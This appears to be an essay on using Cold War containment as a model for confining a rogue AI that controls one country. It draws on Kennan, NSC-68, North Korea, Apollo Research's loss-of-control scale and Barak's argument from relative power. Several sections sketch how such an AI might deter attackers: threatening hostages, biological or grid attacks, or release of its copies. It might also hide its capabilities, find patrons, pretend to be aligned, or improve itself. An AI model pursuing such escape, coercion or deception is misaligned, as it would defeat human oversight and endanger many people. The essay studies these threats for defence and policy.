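# Cold War containment as a model for living with a rogue AI confined to one place

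## What containment was, and what an AI-held enclave would be

Containment was the policy that the United States and its allies followed toward the Soviet Union from the late 1940s until its breakup in 1991. They tried to hold the Soviet Union within its existing limits by pressure short of war, rather than conquer or appease it, and expected it to weaken or mellow. The United States and South Korea have dealt with North Korea in much the same way since 1953.

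Containment might also be used against a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and that no human can correct or switch off. If such an AI gained control of only one company's sites, a region, or a country, people outside could attack it, make a deal with it, or confine it there and wait. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has compared such an AI to North Korea, a comparison that makes waiting sound bearable. Whether it would be depends on why waiting was a reasonable policy in 1947 and how many of those reasons apply to an AI.

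### Kennan's two texts

The first text of containment was a telegram that George Kennan, then in charge of the American embassy in Moscow, sent on 22 February 1946 in reply to a query from the State Department. Kennan (1946), in *George F. Kennan's "long telegram", 1946*, traced Soviet hostility to the insecurity of Russia's rulers, who had long sensed that their form of rule was fragile and could not stand comparison with the West. They looked for safety only in a "patient but deadly struggle" to destroy rival power, never in compromise with it. On this account, the hostility came from needs inside Russia, so foreigners could not end it through persuasion or concessions.

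The end of the telegram is more hopeful. Kennan wrote that Soviet leaders did not work to fixed plans or take unnecessary risks. They responded to force rather than argument, and they usually withdrew when they met strong resistance. An opponent of the Soviets that had enough force and made clear it was ready to use it would therefore rarely need to do so. Kennan thought the West could solve the problem without a general war.

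In July 1947 Kennan put the case to the public in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (Kennan, 1947), published in *Foreign Affairs* under the pseudonym X. He attributed Soviet caution to the communist belief that capitalism was bound to fall. Because Soviet leaders had no timetable to keep, they had no reason to gamble what they already held on a quick win, and they could retreat before superior force without panic. Kennan compared Soviet policy to a stream that fills every nook open to it and settles against the barriers it cannot pass. This made Moscow easier to deal with than Napoleon or Hitler, because it would give way at particular points, but also harder, because no single defeat would discourage it.

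Kennan therefore wanted the United States to spend years meeting Soviet pressure with counter-force wherever it appeared. It should avoid threats and bluster, and word its demands so that Moscow could comply without humiliation, since a government cornered in public may refuse even when complying is in its interest. If the West could keep this up for ten to fifteen years, he expected the strain to end in "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power", because he believed the system was already decaying from within. He also wanted the United States to be seen coping well with its own problems, because the supposed decline of capitalism sustained communist belief.

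Kennan's article was vague about how and where to contain the Soviet Union. A reader could easily take "counter-force" to mean armies, and the shifting points at which to apply it to mean everywhere. According to Milestone Documents' *George F. Kennan*, he had mainly economic and political pressure in mind, and he regretted not having been more specific about the policy's geographical limits.

### NSC-68 and the longer line

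Within three years Washington had adopted something close to that reading. In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb, up to three years earlier than most American estimates. Meanwhile, Communists were consolidating their control of mainland China. In January 1950 Truman ordered a review of American aims in peace and war. Paul Nitze, who had replaced Kennan as head of the State Department's planning staff, led the drafting of the resulting report, the National Security Council's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)* (1950).

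NSC 68, reprinted in *Forging the Strategy of Containment*, defines containment as an effort, by all means short of war, to block further Soviet expansion, expose the falsity of Soviet claims, shrink the Kremlin's control and influence, and foster the "seeds of destruction" in the Soviet system until Moscow at least behaved by generally accepted international standards. Only the first of these aims was to confine the Soviet Union, while the rest were attempts to change it.

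Nitze's group attached two conditions to containment. The containing powers must have superior overall strength, without which containment was "no more than a policy of bluff". They must also keep negotiation possible and let Moscow back down without losing face. The group judged that the United States was failing to meet either condition. The American economy was about four times the size of the Soviet one ($250 billion of national product in 1949 against $65 billion), but the Soviet Union was using nearly all its resources while the United States had barely begun to mobilise, and to that extent the larger economy gave the United States no advantage.

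Kennan had expected time to weaken the Soviet Union. Nitze's group agreed that the Soviet system might decay if someone checked its advance, but expected its arsenal to grow in the meantime. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 and would have 200 by mid-1954, enough for a surprise attack that would seriously damage the United States.

The drafters then compared four courses: carrying on as before, retreating into the Western Hemisphere, going to war soon, and building up strength fast. They rejected war because atomic weapons alone would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and many people at home and abroad would doubt that a surprise attack was just. They made an exception for a counterattack against a Soviet strike already on its way. They chose the build-up and set no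 geographical limit on it, writing that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere."

Truman first asked what the paper's proposals would cost and did not endorse it. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and Truman signed the paper in September. The sum requested for the armed services rose from less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to more than $60 billion in 1951.

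The historian John Lewis Gaddis centred his account of American strategy on the difference between these two versions of containment. Kennan's was a strongpoint defence, which meant holding the places whose loss would change the balance of power and accepting losses elsewhere. Nitze's was a perimeter defence, which meant holding the whole line; the course notes in Dickinson College's *NSC-68 (1950)* classify it the same way. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Gaddis calls the two approaches asymmetrical and symmetrical containment, and finds a weakness in each. A strongpoint defence suits a side with limited means and lets it choose where and how to compete. But a place that looks peripheral can turn out to be vital, as South Korea did in 1950, and by then the defender may have to choose between escalating and doing nothing. A perimeter defence avoids that problem if the defender has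 enough resources, but it lets the opponent decide where the next fight takes place. Gaddis gives Vietnam as an example. He presents this as a pattern in what certain administrations did, not a general theory, and grants that Ronald Reagan's administration broke it by spending heavily while still choosing where and how to compete.

Anyone who tried to contain an AI would also have to choose between defending a few strong points and defending a whole perimeter. The strong points might be chip factories, AI laboratories, weapons sites and the largest data centres. The perimeter would include every networked computer on which the AI could run and every person it could pay or persuade. Guarding only the strong points would mean assuming that an AI scattered over ordinary rented servers could never become dangerous. American planners made a similar assumption when they judged that South Korea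 was not vital to defend, but the United States sent troops there after North Korea invaded in 1950.

### Three premises, and Korea after 1953

Despite their differences, Kennan and the group Nitze led agreed that the Soviet Union was hostile but patient, that the West could contain it without war, and that it would change over time.

Containment depended on Soviet patience more than it may seem. A hostile opponent in a hurry attacks when it is blocked, and containment then only determines where the war begins. Kennan inferred this patience from the Soviet doctrine that history was on the Soviet side. Nitze's group trusted the doctrine less, and saw no reason to think that the Kremlin would hold back if it ever became convinced that one blow would finish the United States. A rogue AI might have no doctrine to study. If it was patient, that would be because waiting was to its advantage, and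 its calculation could change within a week, for instance if it learned that its opponents were about to build something stronger.

Kennan believed the West could contain the Soviet Union without war because, as he saw it, Soviet leaders valued what they already had, noticed when they were outmatched, and preferred retreating to gambling. An AI might well share these traits, since they are sensible for almost any agent with long-term aims. But Kennan had three decades of Soviet conduct to learn from, and the first people to face a rogue AI with territory would have no comparable record.

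North Korea shows that an opponent can stay within its limits for decades without mellowing. The armistice of July 1953 stopped the fighting, but no peace treaty followed. The two armies drew back from a line across the peninsula, leaving a demilitarised strip four kilometres wide. That October the United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea, and it has kept troops there ever since. American sanctions cut off most trade, and the UN Security Council added its own after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. Containment has prevented a second invasion, but it has not achieved its other purpose of mellowing the regime. More than seventy years later the same family rules the North, and it has nuclear weapons that it built while under containment. A rogue AI contained as well as North Korea has been would still be there, perhaps indefinitely, and perhaps better armed than at the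 start.

### A loss of control that stays in one place

Writers on AI risk often speak of "loss of control" without saying how much control is lost, or for how long. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who test them, proposed a scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage in money. They placed each of the 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI from doing more harm and the harmful process it has already started.

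From this they derived three degrees, which Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sets out in short form for policymakers:

- Deviation is harm or inconvenience that people can easily stop. Stix and colleagues give the case of a coding system that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They put the upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from an American government assessment of national risks.
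- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as harm can be, and permanent. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

An AI-held enclave is a bounded place, such as a company's sites, a region or a country, where a rogue AI controls the computers, power supply and people. Apollo's researchers do not discuss enclaves as such, but on their scale an enclave would be a bounded case, because the damage stops at a border, however severe it is inside. Their examples include an AI that escalates a military conflict and causes devastation that remains at least geographically constrained.

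An enclave would differ from most bounded cases in how long it lasted. In another scenario that Stix and colleagues cite, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, despite resistance, and begin a slow recovery. An enclave, however, might last indefinitely, because the surest way to end it is an attack, and the people outside have decided against one.

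The Apollo chart could not have shown an enclave, which would combine limited severity with very high persistence. Stix and colleagues found persistence hard to estimate separately, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, and every scenario they plotted is about as persistent as it is severe. They defend this as a fair approximation for their 12 scenarios, and it may be. An enclave would also remain a bounded loss of control only as long as somebody kept it bounded. Stix and colleagues note that a scenario can cascade from one degree into another, and that events in a single country could set off a strict loss of control that reaches everyone.

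### An example country

A concrete case makes these questions easier to handle. The following country is an invention for illustration and stands for no real one.

A rogue AI controls a country of several million inhabitants. The country has about 1% of the world's AI compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run AI systems. It has its own power stations but no factory that can make advanced chips. Cables and satellites still link it to networks abroad. The containing side consists of the states, firms and human-controlled AI systems outside the enclave that try to keep the rogue AI confined there.

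Because the enclave has its own power stations, nobody abroad can shut the AI down by cutting off the electricity. It has no chip factory, so the AI must import chips or learn to make them before it can replace those that fail, let alone add more. The inhabitants keep the ports and power lines working, and many of them would die if the containing side bombed the enclave. The network links give the AI money and information, and it could also escape through them.

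The AI's position may be less hopeless than a 1% share of compute suggests. Better software can make a fixed stock of chips do more, and an AI that does research may find that software itself. The Soviet Union had no closely equivalent way to get more out of its steel. The 99-to-1 lead in compute is therefore not directly comparable to the American lead over the opponent that worried Nitze's group, which had a quarter of American output.

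The example assumes that no working copy of the AI runs outside the border and that outsiders know who is in charge inside. Neither would be certain in practice, and the possibility of copies is the sharpest difference from the Soviet case. Kennan described a large Soviet apparatus abroad, made up of foreign communist parties and the labour unions, youth leagues and other bodies they had penetrated. That apparatus needed people at every point and its directing centre stayed in Moscow, whereas a copy of the AI on a foreign server would be a second centre.

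### Other things people call containment

Computer security specialists also use "containment" to mean keeping a model inside a secure computer, where it can reach the outside world only through channels its operators monitor. An AI-held enclave, such as a country run by an AI, can exist only if this kind of containment has failed or was never in place.

Mustafa Suleyman, a technology executive who now leads Microsoft's AI division, uses Kennan's word much more broadly. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) applies it to a programme of regulation, safety engineering, licensing, treaties and changes in company culture that would keep the technology as a whole under society's control. He says explicitly that he does not mean Kennan's geopolitics or a sealed box, although he thinks some things, including rogue AI malware, do need to be sealed in. He wants to keep a balance between humans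 and their tools, whereas Kennan wanted one between rival powers. That distinction would not hold for an AI-held enclave, because the tool would itself be one of the rival powers.

Suleyman argues that every foundational technology spreads. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. He considers even nuclear weapons only a partial and uneasy exception. His examples are tools that people wanted to copy, and fewer people might want to copy a rogue AI. If the pattern still holds, anyone trying to keep an AI in one country would be working against technology's usual tendency to spread.

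Apollo's researchers use "contain" in yet another sense, calling a bounded case possible to contain when people can eventually interrupt the harm. Cold War containment left the source of the harm in place and guarded the boundary around it.

### The working parts

Gaddis distrusts any attempt to copy the strategy. In his Hoover Institution essay, he points out that it had one clear target and an end point. It also benefited from conditions that Washington did not control, including Soviet brutality and incompetence. He thinks principles may carry over from one period to another, but that copying a whole strategy is a way to avoid thinking about context. Joshua Dryden, an Air Force major who reviewed *Strategies of Containment*, Gaddis's history of the policy, considers a similar warning the book's greatest strength. A plan for containing a rogue AI should not rely on the AI being incompetent.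 It therefore makes sense to test the policy's seven parts separately, since some may work against an AI where others fail.

1. Superior power. The containing side has to be stronger overall, and a 99-to-1 lead in compute may or may not amount to that.
2. Time. Waiting must weaken the opponent more than it strengthens it.
3. The choice not to strike. Leaders have to pass up an attack while they could still win, and go on passing it up as the opponent grows.
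4. A closed border. Against the Soviet Union this meant holding back goods and technology. Against an AI it would also mean money and code, above all the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has copied the model.
5. Deterrence. A threat works only if it touches something that the opponent values, and nobody can be sure what a rogue AI would value.
6. Agreements. Kennan regarded Soviet signatures as tactical manoeuvres, and Nitze's group would accept only terms that they could enforce, or whose violation they could detect and answer.
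7. Warning. Somebody has to notice that the enclave is breaking out, and somebody with authority has to believe it and act before the chance has gone.

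## Whether superior power is enough: the argument from North Korea

Barak, a Harvard computer science professor who works on OpenAI's alignment team, argued in January 2025 that humanity could survive a superintelligence with hostile aims. His argument, the last of six in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, is the closest the AI literature comes to a case for containment by superior power.

Barak considers Kim Jong Un one of the most "misaligned" people who ever lived. Kim has nuclear bombs and is believed to have biological and chemical weapons. A state with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in output per head. Since the weapons are the same and only the neighbours differ, Barak concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its relative power, not its absolute power. People would be doomed if the world's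 only superintelligence wanted to destroy humanity, but if many parties had one, the outcome would depend on the balance between them.

To apply this to AI, Barak measures intelligence, as a first approximation, by compute. Some compute goes to attackers, some to defenders, and some to neutral users who only want to make money. He thinks order holds today because police forces, armies and others who keep the peace have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI makes resources go further for both sides. It may help attackers more, in which case defenders need a bigger lead. He sees no reason to think it helps them infinitely more, so some lead should be big enough.

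He also expects damage to rise with effort along an S-shaped curve. A small effort does little, a larger one does a great deal, and then the curve flattens, because killing everyone is far harder than killing many. A change in the balance between attackers and defenders stretches or squeezes the curve along the effort axis. He argues that large attacks take disproportionately more effort, since killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing a thousand in many small ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected in the comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong that this may only reflect terrorists' goals, because they may gain little from further deaths and so never try very hard to cause them.

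Barak also doubts that a lack of intelligence holds attackers back. The defenders at Pearl Harbor, on 11 September 2001 and on 7 October 2023 could often have used more of it, and the attackers would probably not have attacked if they had foreseen the consequences. This is only partly comforting about a rogue AI, because one that calculates well would avoid the attacks that backfire but still launch the ones that work.

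Barak ends his argument by rejecting the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", that civilisation will by default be devastated at some level of technology. He argues that human-controlled AIs, so long as they dominate, will discover each dangerous technology first and leave time to prepare. He adds that governments imposed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic that few people would have thought possible when Bostrom wrote in 2019. He does not claim that any of this guarantees safety.

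### How big a lead

In the comments, Barak roughly described the lead he had in mind. The rogue AIs would have to be "completely dominated", with a ratio like that between American and North Korean nuclear forces rather than American and Russian ones.

The United States has somewhat fewer nuclear warheads than Russia and about 60 times as many as North Korea. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that in January 2026 North Korea had around 60 assembled warheads and enough fissile material for at least 90. Russia had about 4,400 usable warheads. Russia and the United States together held about 83% of the world's 9,745, which leaves roughly 3,700 for the United States.

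The economic gap is about as wide, even against South Korea alone. The Bank of Korea estimated the North's national income in 2025 at $33.8 billion, or 1.8% of the South's, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). Income per head was 3.6% of the South's. These figures are rough because, as the Korea Economic Institute's *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China* points out, the North has no functioning financial system or credible central bank, and its prices vary widely by region. But even if the North's national income were twice the estimate, it would be less than 4% of the South's.

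Barak's division into attackers, defenders and neutral users shows why a 99-to-1 lead in compute over the example country may not be enough. The enclave could put nearly all its compute into attack, while most of the compute outside would belong to neutral users. If the outsiders spent 5% of theirs on defence, the defenders would have about five times the enclave's compute. To reach 60 to 1, the outsiders would have to spend about 61%. Nitze's group similarly complained that the American economy was barely mobilised. Barak does see the need for mobilisation, and wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times.

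How high that share must be depends on the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines as a comparison of what each side must invest to win. The idea comes from military studies. Suppose that cancelling one unit of attack takes *k* units of defence. If the enclave attacks with its 1 unit of compute, the outsiders need *k* of their 99:

- If *k* is 5, about 5% of outside compute is enough.
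- If *k* is 50, they need about half of it.
- If *k* is more than 99, they lose even with every data centre outside the enclave working on defence.

Nobody knows *k*, and it must differ from one kind of attack to another. In computer security, the defender has to look for every flaw, while an attacker can use any that the defender missed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to leave defenders with more numerous and more complex products to protect, and perhaps to speed up the discovery of flaws, but also to help defenders design less vulnerable systems. A defender with far more compute could search its own software first, so a 99-to-1 lead might help a lot there. Biology looks worse for defenders, because nobody can patch the human immune system overnight as a company can patch its software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting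 that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

### A century of inventions in five years

The main reply to Barak in the comments does not depend on any one value of *k*. Its author expects that once superintelligent AIs exist, the world will go through about a hundred years of technological progress in five, that some of the inventions will be extremely lethal, and that the human-controlled AIs will fail to defend against at least one of them. Humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with a few very close calls, and several more inventions like that within a few years would probably be too many. An optimist has to believe that a defence against every such invention will exist and be ready in time.

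Some made-up numbers show the force of this. Suppose that ten such technologies appear and that the outsiders have a 95% chance of countering each. If the ten chances are independent, the probability of countering all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

So there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through, even though the defenders are very good at stopping any one of them. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, they would need a 99.5% chance of stopping each one.

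Barak answered that the objection treats the ratio of defence to offence as infinite, and that he did not know why it should be. The commenter denied assuming this and gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825. Stopping it would have taken a finite amount of effort and intelligence, but more than anyone alive then could have mustered in a few years. I think the commenter is right that a finite ratio is not enough for Barak's conclusion. The ratio also has to be smaller than the defenders' actual lead, and the defence has to be ready before the attack.

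The assumption of independence is easier to attack, because one cause could decide all ten cases. At the extreme, there is a 95% chance that the outsiders' AI can counter everything and a 5% chance that it can counter nothing, so the chance of surviving all ten is 95% rather than 60%. Barak's picture leans toward this extreme, because a large lead in compute and a government that can act fast would each help against every threat. If half of the 5% risk on each technology came from a shared cause and the other half were independent, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 75%.

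But if no two failures ever happened together, the chance of countering all ten threats would be only 50%. Something like this could happen if the defences competed for the same compute. For example, if each threat has a *k* of 10 and the outsiders must prepare for each as though the enclave would put everything into it, they would need 100 units with no overlap between the defences, and they have 99. Ten chances of 95% therefore give an overall chance between 50% and 95%, depending on how the failures coincide. The 60% figure is near the low end of that range, and I would expect the true chance to be higher if the 95% were right.

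The calculation also leaves out that a rogue AI could choose its method of attack. Suppose the outsiders could counter nine of the technologies with 99% probability and the tenth with only 60%. Their average would still be about 95%, but an enclave that had one attempt and knew to use the tenth would have a 40% chance of success. It might not know which technology to use, and it might not want to risk what it already held; North Korea, for example, has never used its warheads.

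### Fifty attackers and five thousand defenders

Greenblatt and Barak came closest to estimating how far defenders would need to outnumber attackers. Greenblatt's example was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. He thought about 50 experts trying to do as much damage as possible could in principle use them to kill most of humanity. Barak, who said he was no expert in biology, thought 5,000 experts preparing against 50 would have a good chance of stopping such an attack. Greenblatt replied that it might plausibly take more than 5,000 to keep deaths below 30%, and that the required ratio could be well over 100 to 1. Another commenter thought the organisms would be too hard to build and that people could ultimately counter them.

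If expertise is proportional to compute, as Barak assumes, the outsiders' lead over the example country almost exactly matches his ratio of 5,000 to 50, or 100 to 1. They would have to put all their compute into this one threat to reach that ratio, and if Greenblatt is right, even that would not be enough. Both men offered their figures only as guesses, but the example shows that informed people may disagree about whether a lead that sounds overwhelming is sufficient.

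They also disagreed about the top of the S-shaped curve. Barak guessed that killing 99% of people would be at least ten times as hard as killing 90%. Greenblatt thought it would be closer to twice as hard. Greenblatt added that defeating an AI after it had killed 90% of humanity would not comfort most people, and Barak accepted this.

The shape of the curve also matters because a successful attack changes the balance of power. In Greenblatt's example, an AI with 0.1% of the world's resources destroys 99.95% of its adversaries and then has more than those that remain. The example country has 1%, so it would draw level by destroying 99% of the capacity outside. An attack using disease would be unusually one-sided, because it kills people but leaves computers running. Unlike North Korea's rulers, an AI could not catch a disease it released, but it would still lose the people who keep its ports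 and power lines working, unless it could protect them or had machines to replace them.

Greenblatt still thought people could potentially win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans. He guessed that defence would not be at a great disadvantage once technology had reached its limits, though defence might be very expensive. One of his examples was housing everyone in buildings as secure as the laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens.

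He also mentioned the alternative of preventing a rogue superintelligence from existing for long or doing much. The commenter who brought up the asteroid made the related point that for some technologies the only effective defence may be to stop anyone from starting, perhaps through mass surveillance. Containment gives up much of this, because the containing side has decided to let the AI go on existing and has no inspectors inside the enclave. It can limit what goes in and try to block what comes out, but it can't control the research done inside. This seems to me a more serious problem for the North Korean analogy than the size of the lead.

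### What sixty warheads buy

North Korea also supports a less comfortable conclusion than the one Barak draws. Its weakness explains why it cannot conquer its neighbours, but not why they leave the regime in place even though the United States could destroy it.

A large part of the explanation is that even a few warheads could do more damage than victory would be worth. Kristensen and Korda think North Korea's programme is meant to hold both regional and intercontinental targets at risk. If it fired ten warheads at foreign cities, and missile defences had an independent 95% chance of stopping each, there would be a 40% chance of losing at least one city. If it fired all 60, the chance would be about 95%. An attacker might destroy many of the warheads on the ground, but would have to be confident of destroying almost all of them. Nuclear weapons favour offence so strongly that even an opponent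 with an economy 55 times as large has no reliable defence.

Nuclear warheads are only part of the reason nobody has invaded North Korea. Nobody invaded between the armistice and its first nuclear test either. Seoul is within range of Northern artillery, and China had sent an army to save the North in 1950. Still, Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, says in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that influential people, including some world leaders, now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. He thinks relying on them could significantly increase nuclear risks.

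Barak's principle therefore needs a restriction. Relative power limits what a hostile state can take from others. But whether others could accept the consequences of removing it depends more on the absolute damage it could do while losing, and a small, poor state can do a lot. The comparison with North Korea implies that even if the world could live with a rogue AI, it might have no acceptable way to remove it.

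North Korea is also less of a pariah than it was. The Korea Times reports that, by the Bank of Korea's estimates, the North's economy grew by more than 3% in each of the three years to 2025 and is now larger than in 2017, when the UN imposed sanctions. The bank credits trade with China, state projects, and cooperation with Russia, including making weapons for it. North Korea has also sent Russia around 15,000 combat troops, and its hackers steal money abroad. A weak state can find a patron if it has something a stronger one wants. An AI that could do scientific research on request would have a lot to offer, and one large customer could undo much of the lead that Barak's argument relies on.

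### What an enclave could threaten

To get the same protection, an AI-held enclave would need some way of doing damage that outsiders could not bear and could not reliably prevent, though not necessarily nuclear weapons. An AI that took over a nuclear-armed country might inherit this ability. The example country has no nuclear weapons, so its AI would have to find another way to do such damage.

The AI would hold several million people, whom it could threaten to kill or leave to die in the fighting. This would protect it from a government that cared about them, but less well from one that thought its own survival was at stake. The AI might also threaten a biological attack, or use its network links to threaten power grids, hospitals or banks abroad. It might say that an attack on the enclave would trigger the release of copies of itself. North Korea has no close equivalent to this last threat,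 because a collapsing regime cannot copy itself to other places.

For these threats to work, outsiders would have to believe them. North Korea showed that it had a bomb by testing one, and the test did not make its next bomb less useful. But an AI that demonstrated a way into a foreign power grid would show the grid's owners what to repair. It might therefore keep its best methods secret, leaving outsiders to guess whether it had any. They might underestimate the AI and attack an enclave that could hurt them badly. Or they might overestimate it and leave alone an enclave they could have removed with little harm, a mistake that would look like successful containment for years.

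### The AIs on the outside

So far the 99% of compute outside the enclave has counted as on the human side. A commenter who thought Bostrom's hypothesis probably false agreed that the world would probably be fine if many projects and nations had superintelligence and most of the systems were aligned. But the commenter expected power over AI to be much more concentrated, and the most powerful systems to be misaligned, because companies that aligned theirs would move somewhat more slowly. Barak replied that alignment is crucial to making AI useful, so companies have an incentive to work on it. The commenter answered that an AI only pretending to be aligned would also seem useful, until it was too late.

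AIs are much more alike than people are, so whatever made one of them go rogue may be present in others, although different firms may well give their systems different values. If the AI in the enclave began as a commercial model, its close relatives might be running in thousands of data centres outside. Governments might then have to switch off some of their best defenders, or trust them without knowing whether they should. Either way, the lead would be smaller than 99 to 1. Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misalignment and loss of control among the ways things might go wrong by 2030.

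*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that catastrophe is not certain even if an AI is misaligned and vastly stronger than humans. The paper first considers an AI on which humans can still impose credible sanctions, then one that is too strong to punish but must compete with rivals for what humans produce, and finally one with no rivals. Its bleakest case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. An enclave's AI would have some stake in people while it needed their labour, but might have none afterwards.

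## Whether time favours the containing side: Soviet decline and AI self-improvement

Containment means waiting, so it makes sense only if waiting weakens the opponent more than it strengthens it. A 99-to-1 lead in compute doesn't establish this, because it measures the balance at only one moment. Kennan expected waiting to weaken the Soviet Union in this way, and we can now check his reasons against what happened.

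### Kennan's forecast

Kennan thought the Soviet government had built its heavy industry in a way it could not sustain, by using forced labour and neglecting farming, housing, transport and consumer goods. The country wanted to become a great industrial power, but it had no proper highway network, and it built hastily and maintained badly. The terror and the war had worn its people out, and he thought even the cruellest dictatorship could not drive them past certain physical limits.

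Kennan also doubted that the regime could safely change leaders. It had done so only once, when Stalin succeeded Lenin, and that took twelve years and led to millions of deaths. In 1947 the same small group still ran the party, though well over half of the members had joined since its last congress. If rivals at the top appealed to those members for support, the party might split. Nothing else in the country could then take over, because the party tolerated no other organisation. The Soviet Union might change "overnight from one of the strongest to one of the weakest" of societies. Kennan admitted that he could not prove any of this, but he thought it a strong possibility that the decay was well advanced.

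### How the forecast turned out

Kennan's ten to fifteen years ran out between 1957 and 1962, and at that point the forecast looked wrong. Stalin had died in 1953, and his heirs had fought over his place without splitting the party. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first man in 1961. Its economy was also gaining on the American one. Estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison put Soviet output at about 35% of American output in 1950. From there they run as follows, with growth to the nearest half point:

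| Decade | Soviet growth per year | American growth per year | Soviet output as a share of American at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 5% | 3.5% | 41% |
| 1960s | 5% | 4% | 44% |
| 1970s | 2.5% | 3% | 40% |
| 1980s | 1.5% | 3% | 34% |

Comparisons between a planned economy and a market economy are rough. Nitze's group estimated Soviet output at about a quarter of American output in 1949, while the CIA put it above half for much of the 1970s and 1980s. But Maddison and the CIA agree that Soviet growth slowed sharply after the 1960s. Anyone who checked Kennan's forecast in 1970 would have wrongly concluded, from twenty years of evidence, that time favoured Moscow.

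The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer traced the slowdown to diminishing returns. Soviet planners kept adding machines to a workforce that grew slowly. Any economy that does this gets less from each extra machine, but the Soviet economy was unusually bad at substituting machines for workers, so its returns fell faster. Easterly and Fischer also found tentative evidence that military spending contributed modestly.

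That finding bears on a long dispute about how much containment contributed to the Soviet collapse of 1991. People who credit Western pressure point out that the arms race took a much larger share of Soviet output than of American output, that export controls kept out Western technology, and that Reagan increased the strain in the 1980s. The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks the Soviet Union of 1985 was stagnant but stable, and could have lasted for years if Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had not undermined the party that held it together. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic policy after the collapse, blamed the fall in oil prices, which left Moscow unable to pay for imported grain. Kennan himself wrote in *The New York Times* in 1992 that nobody had won the Cold War, and that hard-line American policy had if anything delayed change in Moscow.

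These accounts are partly compatible, since a state that spends heavily on arms is less able to survive a fall in oil prices. They also fit Kennan's forecast fairly well. He was about thirty years off on the date, but right that the country would break up quickly once the party lost control. It seems most likely that containment kept Soviet leaders from escaping their problems through conquest and kept the peace while those problems grew, but did not cause the problems. If so, containing an opponent without such problems would achieve much less.

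### Weaker and better armed

North Korea had most of the weaknesses on Kennan's list. It lost Soviet aid around 1991, and a famine later in the decade killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Its founder, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994 and his son in 2011, so the regime has been through two of the successions that Kennan thought so dangerous. In the 1990s, many foreign officials expected it to collapse. Instead it tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017 and kept building warheads while its economy fell further behind South Korea's.

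Time therefore favoured the containing side in that North Korea became steadily less able to conquer the South. But it also favoured the North, which became able to destroy cities. The South's growing wealth did little to offset that, because a warhead does as much damage to a rich city as to a poor one.

An AI-held enclave might follow the same path. It could fall further behind in compute every year and still eventually reach the fixed level of skill needed to design a pathogen or disable a foreign power grid. The outsiders' growing lead would protect them only if they used it to build defences against those particular attacks.

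### What could decay inside an enclave

The causes of Soviet decay that Kennan described were all human: exhaustion, resentment, ambition and old age. An AI has no obvious equivalent of exhaustion or resentment, and it does not age, though its chips wear out. The people in the enclave would suffer from isolation, as North Koreans have, but this would weaken the AI only while it needed their work.

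Succession is the Soviet problem most likely to carry over to a rogue AI. An AI that trains a more capable model has to hand power to a successor whose aims it cannot fully check, which is how humans lost control of the AI. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that this risk might make a capable AI not want to improve itself. The argument is reasonable, but the AI could gain a good deal without a successor by rewriting the code that runs its existing model. It might also work out how to check a successor's aims before people do. And if the outsiders were about to build something stronger, the rogue AI might prefer a risky successor to none.

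So an enclave might not decay at all, and the question becomes how fast it could grow.

### Better software on the same chips

Suppose the example country can't buy chips and has only its 1% of the world's compute. It can still improve its software efficiency, the amount of AI work it gets from each chip. Doubling that efficiency helps about as much as doubling the number of chips.

If the AI does its own research, each improvement gives it more or better researchers for the next one. But improvements become harder to find once it has made the easy ones. Economists compare the two effects with a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

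- If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the one before. The AI researchers are by then working twice as fast, so it takes the same time.
- If *r* is above 1, the required effort less than doubles while research speed doubles. Each doubling comes sooner than the last, and progress speeds up until something else limits it.
- If *r* is below 1, the required effort more than doubles. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fades.

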